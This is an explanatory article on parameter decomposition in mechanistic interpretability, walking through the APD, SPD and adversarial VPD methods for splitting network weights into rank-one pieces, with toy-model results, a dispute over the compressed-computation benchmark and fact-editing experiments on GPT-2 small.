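# Parameter decomposition for interpretability: splitting a network's weights into components that correspond to behaviours

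## Weights, activations and why one would split the weights

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that split a trained neural network's weights, the numbers learned in training, into a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. If this works, a researcher can describe what a single piece does, then remove or rewrite it to change one behaviour without affecting the others. The approach belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the procedures inside trained networks. The first paper dates from January 2025, and most of the evidence comes from one group of researchers, centred on the interpretability company Goodfire, and from one language model of 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

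### Inside a language model

A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its weights stay the same for every text, while its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular text, change from token to token. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* compares activations to a model's "thoughts" and weights to its "code". The comparison is loose, but it shows why someone might care about the weights as well as the activations.

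Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions. Simplified a little, they are:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x$ is the vector (the list of numbers) that the model keeps for each token. Several attention heads add to it, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds to it again. At any depth, the vector therefore equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

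The MLP processes each token separately. One matrix turns the token's vector into a longer list of numbers, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and another matrix turns the result back into a vector of the original length. The entries of the longer list are called neurons.

An attention head moves information between tokens using four matrices. The query matrix computes a query vector from the current token, and the key matrix computes a key vector from each token the head can attend to. The value matrix extracts the information each token can pass on, called its value. The better a token's key matches the query, the more its value counts in a weighted sum, which the output matrix turns into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. In a tutorial, McCormick (2025) describes a head as two independent processes, in which the query and key matrices determine where information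 comes from and the value and output matrices determine what information arrives.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the weights of a trained 67-million-parameter network that comes up throughout this subject. The network being decomposed is called the target model. It has four layers, a residual stream of 768 numbers per token, 3,072 neurons in each MLP and six attention heads per layer. Each layer has four attention matrices and two MLP matrices, and these 24 matrices hold about 28 million of the parameters. The rest are in the table that links tokens to vectors, which the researchers did not decompose.

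### A matrix as a sum of pieces

The simplest nonzero matrix has rank one, which means it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. The row is the read direction and the column is the write direction. Given an input, a rank-one matrix computes one number, how strongly the input matches the read direction, and outputs the write direction scaled by that number, so all its outputs lie along the same line.

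Any matrix is a sum of such pieces. Take one with two rows and three columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (0, 0, 4), the matrix outputs (4, 4). The last piece produces all of this output, because the input has no component along the other two read directions.

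Three pieces are more than arithmetic requires. A matrix with two rows never needs more than two, and this split gives exactly the same matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

But now the input (0, 0, 4) needs both pieces, one to produce (4, 0) and the other to produce (0, 4). If real inputs only ever have one nonzero entry, the three-piece split explains every input with a single piece, while the two-piece split sometimes needs two. Bushnaq and colleagues allow more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns because having more pieces available can reduce the number needed to explain each input.

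In the newer methods, a subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. A component is a group of subcomponents that work together and may lie in several matrices.

Both splits in the example are correct, and so are infinitely many others. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, stress that the weights alone cannot determine which split matches the mechanisms a model uses. The choice must also depend on how the model behaves on real data.

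### Superposition and mixed units

The assumption that few entries are active at once matters because networks appear to rely on it. In interpretability, a "feature" is a property of the input, such as being in French, that the network represents as a direction in its activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and restore them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

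Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. The features interfere with each other because their directions overlap. If five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also registers at about 31% of its strength along each neighbour's direction. This interference is tolerable if features rarely occur together and a later nonlinear step filters out small signals. High-dimensional spaces can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

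Superposition would explain why single neurons are often hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. The literature calls such a neuron polysemantic; "mixed" is a plainer word for a neuron, component or subcomponent that serves two or more unrelated functions. Mixed neurons do not prove superposition, however. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey from outside the Goodfire group, points out that they also arise when perpendicular features don't line up with the neurons.

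### Switching pieces off and measuring the change

Researchers test whether a network needs a piece by switching the piece off and looking at the output, which is called ablation. In parameter decomposition, each subcomponent has a mask, a number that multiplies it. A mask of 1 leaves the subcomponent unchanged, 0 removes it, and values in between weaken it. In the three-piece example above, setting the last mask to 0 changes the output for the input (0, 0, 4) from (4, 4) to (0, 0). For the input (5, 0, 0), the output is (10, 0) either way, so the network doesn't need the last piece for that input.

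Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens, and its unit is the nat. A token that the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 nats to the total before averaging. The target model of Bushnaq and colleagues scores 2.71 nats, roughly as if it had given the correct token a one-in-fifteen chance every time.

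KL divergence compares two models with each other, without reference to the correct answer. If the original model gives the possible next tokens probabilities $p_i$ and the altered model gives them $q_i$, the divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence is zero only when the original and altered models make identical predictions. If the original model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the altered model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51 nats. KL divergence is useful for detecting off-target effects, the changes in behaviour that an edit was not meant to cause, because any change in the predictions makes it positive, even one that improves them.

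LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is the usual way to change a model's behaviour with little compute, so it is the baseline for edits made through parameter decomposition. It freezes the original weights $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to $W$, so that the layer computes $Wx + BAx$. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that $B$ usually starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before, and that the product can be permanently added to $W$ after training. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the technique, reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters on GPT-3. For one MLP matrix of the 67-million-parameter model, a rank-one LoRA trains 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. A rank-one addition is the same kind of mathematical object as a subcomponent, but LoRA trains a new piece for a task, whereas parameter decomposition looks for pieces already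 in the weights.

### Decomposing activations, and the complaint against it

Before 2025, most work on mixed units decomposed activations. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of candidate features, only a few of which may be active at a time. Shi and colleagues cite one for GPT-4 with 16 million features. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to find that a certain direction stands for French text, but it doesn't show them which weights produced that signal or what later layers do with it.

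A transcoder goes a step further and imitates a computation. It is a wide, sparse substitute for a layer, usually an MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues define it by

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \text{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes $\text{TC}(x)$ towards the output of the original MLP and penalises large entries in $z$, so that most of them are zero. Each entry of $z$ is one transcoder feature. In a transcoder for the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the researchers found a feature that responds most to word endings such as "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", and so apparently to Polish and other European surnames. In a blind comparison on a larger model they saw an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features, against 38 of 50 for a sparse autoencoder. Later versions imitate more of the network at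 once; a cross-layer transcoder, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, takes the input of one MLP and predicts contributions to the outputs of all later ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues object that all these tools describe the network through a substitute of a different form. Suppose an engineer wants to remove GPT-2's surname feature. Deleting it from the transcoder is easy, but that leaves GPT-2's own weights unchanged. The original MLP has no row or column reserved for the feature and may produce the same effect through many neurons that also do other work. The engineer can either run the model with the transcoder in place of the MLP and accept the transcoder's errors, or find another way to identify which of the original weights to change. The same mismatch makes it hard to predict how the model will behave on texts unlike those used to train the substitute.

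Independent evidence suggests that the substitutes are imperfect. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of the features match single neurons. They take this as a sign that neurons are better units than their reputation suggests. The remaining features varied more between training runs and did not match how the original MLP responds to small changes in its input. Transcoders are also prone to feature splitting, in which one general unit breaks into many narrow ones as the transcoder gets wider.

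This complaint can be overstated. Cao and colleagues note that other researchers have already used sparse autoencoder directions to guide weight edits. They also argue that a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition, because each of its features has a read direction and a write direction. That holds under their definition, which requires the active pieces to reproduce a matrix's output on real data but does not require all the pieces to add up to the matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues' case depends on this second property, because removing a piece is then already an edit to the original model.

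### Decomposing the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) illustrates the idea with a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons in several layers, but if one strings all the network's weights into a single long vector, some direction in that space should correspond to the fact. Changing the weights along that direction should change the output on text that calls for the fact, while removing the direction should have no effect on any other text. Lee Sharkey, a co-author, said in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP that this approach shifts the focus from the results of computations to the computations themselves.

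Superposition is another argument for starting with the weights. A natural way to measure the connection between an early feature and a later one is to project the weight matrix onto both features' directions, which gives a single number. If other features overlap with these two, that number also includes their interference. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which true connections and interference were similar in size, so no threshold could separate them. They add that nobody has yet tested, on a network where the interference is known, whether parameter decomposition does better.

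*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements for a good split of the weights in the current form of the method. The pieces must sum to the original weights. Each input should activate as few of them as possible. Each piece should be as simple as possible, since otherwise the whole network could count as one piece. And on any input, ablating any combination of the inactive pieces should leave the output unchanged. These requirements conflict, so researchers turn them into penalties and train the pieces to balance them.

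Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025 and tried it on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. That June, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) presented SPD, which is more stable and needs less compute. SPD uses rank-one subcomponents and random ablations, and it too was tried on toy networks. In spring 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which adds a search for the most damaging ablations, and used it to decompose the 67-million-parameter language model.

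## The first two methods: attribution and random ablation

APD and SPD start from three of the requirements above, which Braun and colleagues call faithfulness (the pieces sum to the weights), minimality (each input needs few of them) and simplicity. In practice, a simple piece spans few layers and consists of low-rank matrices, meaning that each is the sum of a few rank-one matrices. Splitting a network into its neurons describes it exactly, but the description is long and its units mix different functions.

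Braun and colleagues show with an example why the definition of an inactive piece must be strict. Suppose someone trains 99 specialist networks of the same shape as the target model, each good at one of the target's tasks, and defines a hundredth piece as the target's weights minus the sum of the other 99. The hundred pieces add up to the target exactly, and on any input a single specialist gives the right output, but the specialists may work quite differently from the target. Under the stricter definition, a set of pieces is inactive only if ablating them fully or partly, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged. The hundred pieces fail this test, because halving a few specialists while keeping the hundredth piece produces weights that match neither the target nor any specialist.

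Even the strict definition assumes that a network's mechanisms add up linearly in its weights. This is approximately true in current theories of how networks could compute in superposition, but whether it is true of large trained networks is an empirical question.

### The description-length argument

Braun and colleagues justify these requirements with the minimum description length principle, the principle that the best description of some data is the shortest one. They apply it to what happens inside a network on a single input, counting the bits needed to record which pieces mattered and how much.

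Suppose there are $C$ pieces, all of rank one, and recording the importance of one piece takes $\alpha$ bits. A full list needs $C\alpha$ bits. A list of only the active pieces needs $\alpha+\log_2 C$ bits per entry, since each entry must also identify its piece. With 1,024 pieces and $\alpha = 8$, the full list takes 8,192 bits, while a list of ten active pieces takes 180.

The same arithmetic shows when two pieces should merge into one. If both are active, listing them separately takes 36 bits, while a merged piece needs only one index and takes 26. If only one is active, listing it separately takes 18 bits, while the merged piece still takes 26. Merging therefore saves bits on average only if the pieces usually occur together. With these numbers, two equally common pieces should merge if each is active more than about 62% of the time that the other is.

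For components of any rank, spread over any number of weight matrices, the total is

$$L(x)=\sum_{c\ \text{active}}\Big(\log_2 C+\alpha\sum_{l}\operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big)$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in matrix $l$. The first term rewards minimality and the second rewards simplicity. The constant $\alpha$ sets the resolution: at zero, everything merges back into the whole network, and as it grows without limit, every component ends up with rank one. So the argument doesn't single out one correct size for a component, because researchers still have to choose $\alpha$.

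In the online discussion of the paper, a reader questioned the second term. APD computes one importance value per component, whatever its rank, so recording it should take $\alpha$ bits, not $\alpha$ times the rank. The bit count would then justify minimality but not simplicity. One of the researchers replied that they meant to record the importance of each rank-one part separately, and that the computation does in effect sum over those parts. But he agreed that this was unsatisfying, since nobody needs the separate values to know which components to switch on. The reader suggested keeping simplicity as an extra requirement and accepting a slightly less unified theory. That seems safer, because the bit count is a good motivation for the method but the simplicity requirement needs a separate justification.

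### How APD works

In APD, each component is a set of weights as large as the network. Researchers set the maximum number of components and train them all together using three losses.

The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the target model's weights and the sum of the components. The other two losses apply only to the components that are active on a given input, so APD first has to estimate which those are. Testing every combination of ablations would take far too long. APD instead computes an attribution, an estimate of each component's effect on the output, from the network's gradients:

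$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial f_o(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}$$

Here $f_o$ is one of the network's $d$ outputs, $\theta_i$ is one of its weights, and $P_{c,i}$ is the component's share of that weight. The derivative measures how fast the output changes when the weight changes slightly. Multiplying it by the component's share and adding over all weights estimates how much the output would change if the component were removed. The rest of the formula averages over the outputs.

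APD then keeps the components with the largest attributions. It sets the total number for a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more components than a simple one. It adds the selected components together and runs the network on the same input again, using the sum as the weights. The minimality loss is the difference between this output and the original one. In some experiments Braun and colleagues also compare hidden activations, since the selected components could otherwise produce the right output through different internal computations.

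The simplicity loss would ideally count the ranks of the active components, but rank is a whole number, so it has no useful gradient for training. APD uses singular values instead. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces whose read directions are mutually perpendicular, as are their write directions. The singular values are the sizes of these pieces, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. APD raises each singular value to a power $p$ below 1 and adds up the results. With $p=0.5$, two singular values of 0.5 contribute 1.41 to the sum, while a single one of 1 contributes 1, so training favours concentrating a component in few directions.

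Attribution is the weak point of this procedure because a gradient describes only small changes. If an attention head already attends almost entirely to one token, a slight change to its weights has hardly any effect, so the gradient is close to zero even though removing the component responsible might redirect the head completely. When a reader raised this problem in the online discussion, the researchers answered that they had ablated components one at a time in early versions and seen little difference from the gradients. But they had checked this mostly on a small network with hand-written weights, and they expected plain gradients to fail on larger models.

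### What APD recovered

Braun and colleagues tested APD on networks small enough for them to say in advance what the components ought to be. They began with the superposition model of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses five features into two dimensions and restores them:

$$\hat{x}=\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

Each of the five columns of $W$ is the direction of one feature. If only the third feature is present, the network needs only the third column, so the ideal components are five matrices that each keep one column and have zeros elsewhere. A standard factorisation such as singular value decomposition cannot produce them, because it splits a matrix with two rows into at most two pieces.

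APD found all five. The cosine similarity between a column and its best-matching component averaged 0.998, where 1 means exactly the same direction, and 0.996 in a larger version with 40 features in ten dimensions. But the components were only 89% of the correct length in the small model and 94% in the large one. The researchers suspect that the simplicity loss shrinks each component and that small amounts of its weights end up in others. The small model was also hard to decompose, and APD succeeded only after they computed the attributions from the components instead of the target model.

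The next test used a task the researchers call compressed computation. The network receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, nearly all of them zero, and must output $x_i+\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each input $x_i$. The residual stream carries the $x_i$ part, and an MLP must compute the 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. The trained network seemed to treat all 100 inputs alike, spreading each input's computation over several neurons that were also used for other inputs. APD had 130 components available and learned one for each of the 100 functions.

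To check that these components were separate, the researchers repeatedly switched off a random half of them. The output changed little if the components for the active inputs stayed on, and the error rose sharply if those were switched off too. But the errors fell into two clusters, because some components also helped compute a second function.

A third network did the same task with its 50 neurons split between two layers. APD produced components that spanned both layers, which single-layer tools such as ordinary transcoders cannot do, but more of them mixed two functions. In an appendix, the researchers also decompose a network whose weights they wrote by hand to compute four trigonometric curves. Even in the decomposition they show, which they describe as cherry-picked, some weights ended up in the wrong component. Slightly different settings gave very different results.

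Three problems kept APD confined to toy networks. Every component needs as much memory as the whole network, so 10,000 components for the 28 million decomposed weights of the language model described earlier would require 280 billion numbers. Researchers also have to guess how many components are active per input, which they would rarely know for a real model, and a wrong guess merges mechanisms or splits them. Finally, the simplicity loss counts the rank of each matrix separately, so a mechanism spread over two layers can be penalized more than the same mechanism in one layer.

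### A dispute about the compressed-computation model

The compressed-computation network was meant to test whether decomposition works when a network computes more functions than it has neurons. Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues argue in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) that this network does not compute more functions than it has neurons. Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the APD paper, supervised their work.

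The evidence that the network shared neurons between functions had been its low error. Suppose each of a network's 50 neurons computes a different one of the 100 functions, and the other 50 functions are left out. Each omitted ReLU has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 functions is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06, which seemed to require computing more than 50 functions.

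Bhagat and colleagues trace the advantage to the residual stream. The original network stores its 100 inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. These directions are not exactly perpendicular, so every output contains a little of the other inputs. The MLP can lower the total error by correcting this leakage, without computing any extra ReLUs. The researchers rebuilt the task with the leakage as a separate, adjustable term. As they increased the leakage from zero, the trained network's advantage grew, up to a point. Without leakage, the network did no better than one that ignores half the functions. When they took a network trained with leakage and continued training it on the clean task, its error immediately rose to that level or above.

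APD's components may still describe the trained weights correctly, since the decomposition depends on what the network does, not on why training favoured it. But the experiment no longer shows that parameter decomposition can separate true computation in superposition. One of the researchers behind SPD later agreed in a forum discussion that the model was a poorer test than they had hoped. A better test model, available since July 2026, removes the residual connection and is trained on the fourth power of the error, which gives large mistakes more weight. As a result, it handles all 100 functions about equally well, with five to seven neurons for each. Its creators plan to use it to test decomposition methods.

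### How SPD works

SPD keeps the three requirements and replaces most of the machinery. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}U_cV_c^{\top}$$

where $V_c$ is the read direction and $U_c$ the write direction. Each subcomponent needs only two vectors of storage, like a rank-one LoRA, instead of a full copy of the network's weights. Since every subcomponent already has rank one and lies in one matrix, SPD has no simplicity loss. The price is that researchers must group the subcomponents into larger components afterwards.

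SPD also replaces the gradient attributions and the fixed number of active pieces with a trained predictor of causal importance, a value $g$ between 0 and 1 that indicates how far one can weaken a subcomponent on a given input without changing the output. In the toy experiments, each subcomponent has its own small predictor network, usually with 16 hidden neurons. The network computes $g$ from a single number, the subcomponent activation, which measures how strongly the incoming signal matches the read direction.

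The prediction determines how strongly SPD may ablate the subcomponent during training. SPD draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 and sets the mask to

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r$$

If $g=0.2$ and $r=0.5$, then $m=0.2+0.8\times0.5=0.6$, and the subcomponent acts at 60% of its normal strength. Depending on $r$, the mask can be anywhere between 0.2 and 1. A subcomponent with $g=1$ always keeps its full strength, and one with $g=0$ can have any strength between zero and full.

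Training then balances four losses. A faithfulness loss again compares the sum of the pieces with the original weights. A reconstruction loss measures how far the output moves from the target model's output when random masks are applied to all the matrices at once. Masking them all together gives a noisy signal, so a second reconstruction loss masks one layer at a time. Finally, the importance loss adds up $g^p$ over all subcomponents, which pushes every prediction towards zero. This stops the predictors from setting every $g$ to 1 and never ablating anything, so a subcomponent keeps a high importance only if weakening it damages the output.

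The random masks apply the strict definition of an inactive piece. If SPD simply removed everything it predicted to be unimportant, the remaining subcomponents could come to depend on those pieces being absent, as the specialist networks in the earlier example do. Random masking also answers a reader's worry, raised in the discussion of APD, that learned masks might pick out mechanisms the model doesn't have. One of the researchers replied that the masked network cannot use the masks for useful computation if the output has to stay the same at every degree of ablation. SPD checks only a random sample of the possible masks, which rarely includes the most damaging ones, so VPD later added a search for them.

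The importance loss also discourages needless splitting. If SPD divides a necessary subcomponent in two, the output depends on both halves, so each has an importance of about 1 and the total rises from about 1 to about 2. By contrast, in a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on squared activations, dividing one feature of strength 1 into two of strength 0.5 lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.5.

### What SPD recovered

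Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents to decompose a model with five features in two dimensions. Five subcomponents each learned one column of the matrix, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The average cosine similarity between the learned and true columns was 1.000, and the learned columns were 99% of the correct length. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the directions matched equally well and the lengths were 101% of the correct value. SPD avoided the shrinkage seen in APD because it penalises predicted importance rather than the size of the weights.

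The researchers then tested the APD paper's argument that parameter decomposition should avoid feature splitting. A wider transcoder can always imitate a layer that applies the same linear map to every input by using more and narrower features, each active less often. In parameter decomposition, the pieces must sum to the original matrix and the output must survive ablation, so extra pieces should bring no benefit. The researchers inserted a two-by-two identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, in the middle of the five-feature network. SPD again had 20 subcomponents available for the identity matrix and used two, the minimum for a matrix of rank two. APD failed on this network. The result supports the argument for a purely linear map, the easiest case, but doesn't show that splitting never occurs after a nonlinearity.

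The two methods disagreed on the compressed-computation network. Both split the MLP's input matrix into 100 pieces, one per function. For the output matrix, APD had also found 100 pieces, while SPD found 50 that were active together on nearly every input and so behaved like one component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues consider APD's answer an error caused by a bad choice of the number of active components. Their reasons are that SPD's pieces match the neurons' contributions more closely and don't partly serve second functions. But they also write that they were originally unsure what the right answer for the output matrix was, so this part of the experiment compares the two methods without a known solution to check either against.

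A critic in a forum discussion thought SPD was less useful because it left the MLP's output matrix whole. The critic expected the matrix to split into one piece per computed function, and said that leaving it whole didn't explain how 50 neurons produce 100 results. One of the SPD researchers replied that reading out each result separately would be very noisy. He argued that a network that computes in superposition usually does best to apply one linear map to everything, so a decomposition should show one map. He added that he had made the same assumption as the critic until another researcher corrected him.

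SPD's decomposition also depends on how heavily researchers weight the importance loss. If the weight is too small, several subcomponents of the input matrix respond to the same input. If it is too large, the output matrix breaks into about 100 pieces, the importance values fall far below 1, and reconstruction gets worse. On a toy network, researchers can compare the results with the mechanisms they expect. For real models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest indirect checks, such as inserting an identity matrix into a language model and seeing whether the decomposition returns it as a single high-rank component.

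SPD handled both the task with neurons in two layers and a three-layer version, with 102 inputs and 51 neurons, that had been too hard for APD. In both, each function had its own subcomponents in the input matrices of every layer, while the output matrices formed one large component. The researchers could tell which subcomponents belonged together because they already knew the functions. The results for these deeper networks varied with the random starting values.

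### From toy networks to transformers

None of these networks processes text. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, November 2025) extended SPD to transformers. Christensen and Smith worked independently of Goodfire, although they used its open-source code and discussed the project with the SPD researchers.

Christensen and Smith's main change was to add a small attention layer to the predictor of causal importance, so that $g$ can depend on the surrounding tokens and on position. In the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first for what follows "manager". A predictor that receives only the local signal would give both the same importance if their activations were the same.

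They tested this on a toy version of an induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern seen earlier in the text. Each training sequence consists of random tokens, with one special token appearing somewhere in the middle and again at the end. The network must output the token that followed the special token the first time. It has two layers with one attention head each. In the first layer of the expected solution, the token to be copied attends to the special token just before it, which marks it as the token that comes next. In the second layer, the special token at the end attends to the marked token and copies its identity.

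SPD found a structure that fits this account. The query, key and value matrices of the first layer each used one subcomponent, as did the query and key matrices of the second. The second layer's value matrix used 11, about five at a time, which makes sense because it has to transmit which of 128 possible tokens to copy. The subcomponents were active almost only at the positions where the two-step solution requires them. To test part of this account, the researchers removed the position information that the token to be copied uses for its query in the first layer. Its attention to the preceding special token fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

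The decomposed network's final predictions closely matched the original's. Its attention patterns matched less well in the first layer (KL divergence of 0.385) than in the second (0.002). Training compared the networks' outputs only at the last token, so it did little to preserve attention at positions that don't affect that token.

Christensen and Smith then turned to GPT-2 small, a real but old language model, and decomposed it on only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Most of the model's weights are irrelevant to these sentences, so training can write new computations into the unused subcomponents instead of describing the ones GPT-2 already performs. They tried to prevent this with losses that replace a random selection of layers and leave the rest of GPT-2 unchanged, so that no subcomponent can depend on the others being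 present.

The two sentences needed 96 active subcomponents. Christensen and Smith call this a 99% reduction in size, but they warn that a head still has an effect when its query and key subcomponents are all inactive, because it attends equally to every token. In the first layer's MLP, two subcomponents were active only on "obe" and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods". The researchers then edited GPT-2's original weights to suppress these directions. Suppressing the direction for "Woods" made "golf" much less likely and left the other sentence largely unaffected. For basketball, they had to suppress the directions for both "obe" and "Bryant" to get the full effect, perhaps because "Kobe" suggests the sport on its own while "Tiger" doesn't usually refer to a person. When asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the edited model still answered "Tiger Woods". The researchers also checked the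 edits on 100 synthetic facts to make sure the effect wasn't limited to the training sentences.

The edit itself was somewhat broader than removing a subcomponent. If $\hat{v}$ and $\hat{u}$ are the read and write directions scaled to length 1, the researchers replaced the matrix $W$ with

$$W-(\hat{u}^{\top}W\hat{v})\,\hat{u}\hat{v}^{\top}$$

This deletes everything that $W$ transmits from $\hat{v}$ to $\hat{u}$, including any contribution from other subcomponents with overlapping directions. The experiment therefore shows that SPD found directions that matter for the two facts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the subcomponents themselves.

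It also doesn't settle where GPT-2 stores the facts. Christensen and Smith suggest that some facts originate in the very first MLP, whereas earlier work placed them nearer the middle of the network. They also cite research showing that editing one part of a model can change a fact stored elsewhere. And a decomposition trained on two sentences cannot show what the same weights do in other texts. The subcomponent for "Woods" might respond only to Tiger Woods or to many surnames, and finding out would require decomposing the model on a large and varied body of text.

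## Adversarial ablation: finding components that can safely be switched off

Bushnaq and colleagues had to change how SPD tests its subcomponents before they could decompose a language model on a large and varied body of text. Random masks had worked on many toy networks. On language models, however, a decomposition could do well on average under random masks and still contain some combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal made the model's predictions worse than random guesses. VPD searches for such combinations during training.

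### What random masks miss

Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a possible next token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both seem unimportant in a test that only removes them together. Removing just one shifts the logit by 5, which changes the token's odds by a factor of about 148. Both are therefore important for this input under the strict definition of an inactive subcomponent.

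Cancellation of this kind can make a wrong explanation look right. In the online discussion of *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), a critique of circuits found by pruning, one of the VPD researchers pointed out that someone who removes most of a large network can get almost any result from the few parts that remain, by removing sets of important parts whose effects cancel in the right way. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore don't train VPD to reproduce the output from the important subcomponents alone. They report that doing so makes the match almost perfect, but that this doesn't show that the subcomponents capture more of the target model's computation.

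Random masks would reveal a single pair of subcomponents that cancel. If one adds 5 to the score and the other subtracts 5, masks drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 change the score by about 1.7 on average, and training can correct this. Random masks are less effective when many subcomponents cancel. Suppose 100 of them each add 0.05 to the score and another 100 each subtract 0.05. Random masks weaken both groups by about half, so the score typically changes by only about 0.2. But keeping the first group and removing the second still changes the score by 5.

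In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues reasoned that random masks have some chance of testing any given combination. But with 200 subcomponents, the chance that every mask lands within 0.1 of its value in the damaging combination is 1 in 10<sup>200</sup>, so more random samples wouldn't help. The average damage would have to be exactly zero to guarantee that no harmful combination exists, and in practice it never is.

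Random masks almost never switch off all the unimportant subcomponents together, because on average they leave each at half strength. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition of the language model with the same settings but no adversary. The decomposition trained with the adversary predicted text better, especially when the masks removed nearly all of every unimportant subcomponent.

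### How VPD trains a decomposition

VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents, its predicted causal importances and its formula for the masks, $m=g+(1-g)\,r$. SPD always draws $r$, called the source of the mask, at random.

For the 67-million-parameter model, the researchers provided 38,912 subcomponents. In each layer, the two MLP matrices got 3,072 and 3,584, the query and key matrices 512 each, and the value and output matrices 1,024 each. The query and key matrices have 768 rows and columns, so 512 rank-one pieces may be too few to rebuild them exactly. VPD assigns whatever is missing to an extra piece for each matrix, the delta component:

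$$\Delta = W-\sum_{c=1}^{C}U_cV_c^{\top}$$

With the delta component included, the pieces always add up to the original matrix. In SPD they did so only approximately.

A delta component can have any rank, so it could hold complicated computations that the subcomponents fail to describe. To discourage this, VPD fixes the delta component's importance at 0, so the output must stay the same whether the component is on, off or anything in between. VPD also penalises the component's squared size. For the first 400 steps, training reduces only this penalty, which gives the subcomponents a reasonable starting point.

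VPD's predictor of causal importance is much larger than SPD's. VPD uses one transformer for all subcomponents, while SPD uses a small network for each. For every token, the transformer receives the inputs to all 24 weight matrices, 27,648 numbers in total, and returns 38,912 importances. It can use later tokens as well as earlier ones. This helps because a subcomponent may matter only if a later token retrieves the information it produced.

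The predictor has eight layers, a width of 2,048 and about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the target model. Researchers need it to tell quickly which subcomponents the model needs for a new text, but it isn't part of the decomposed model. Bushnaq and colleagues think a more specialised design could predict more accurately.

They also fixed a flaw in SPD that had let predicted importances fall slightly below zero, which produced negative masks and made training unstable. Ruling out negative masks removed most of the false splitting that SPD had shown under a heavy importance loss, so the splitting had come largely from this flaw rather than from penalising importance.

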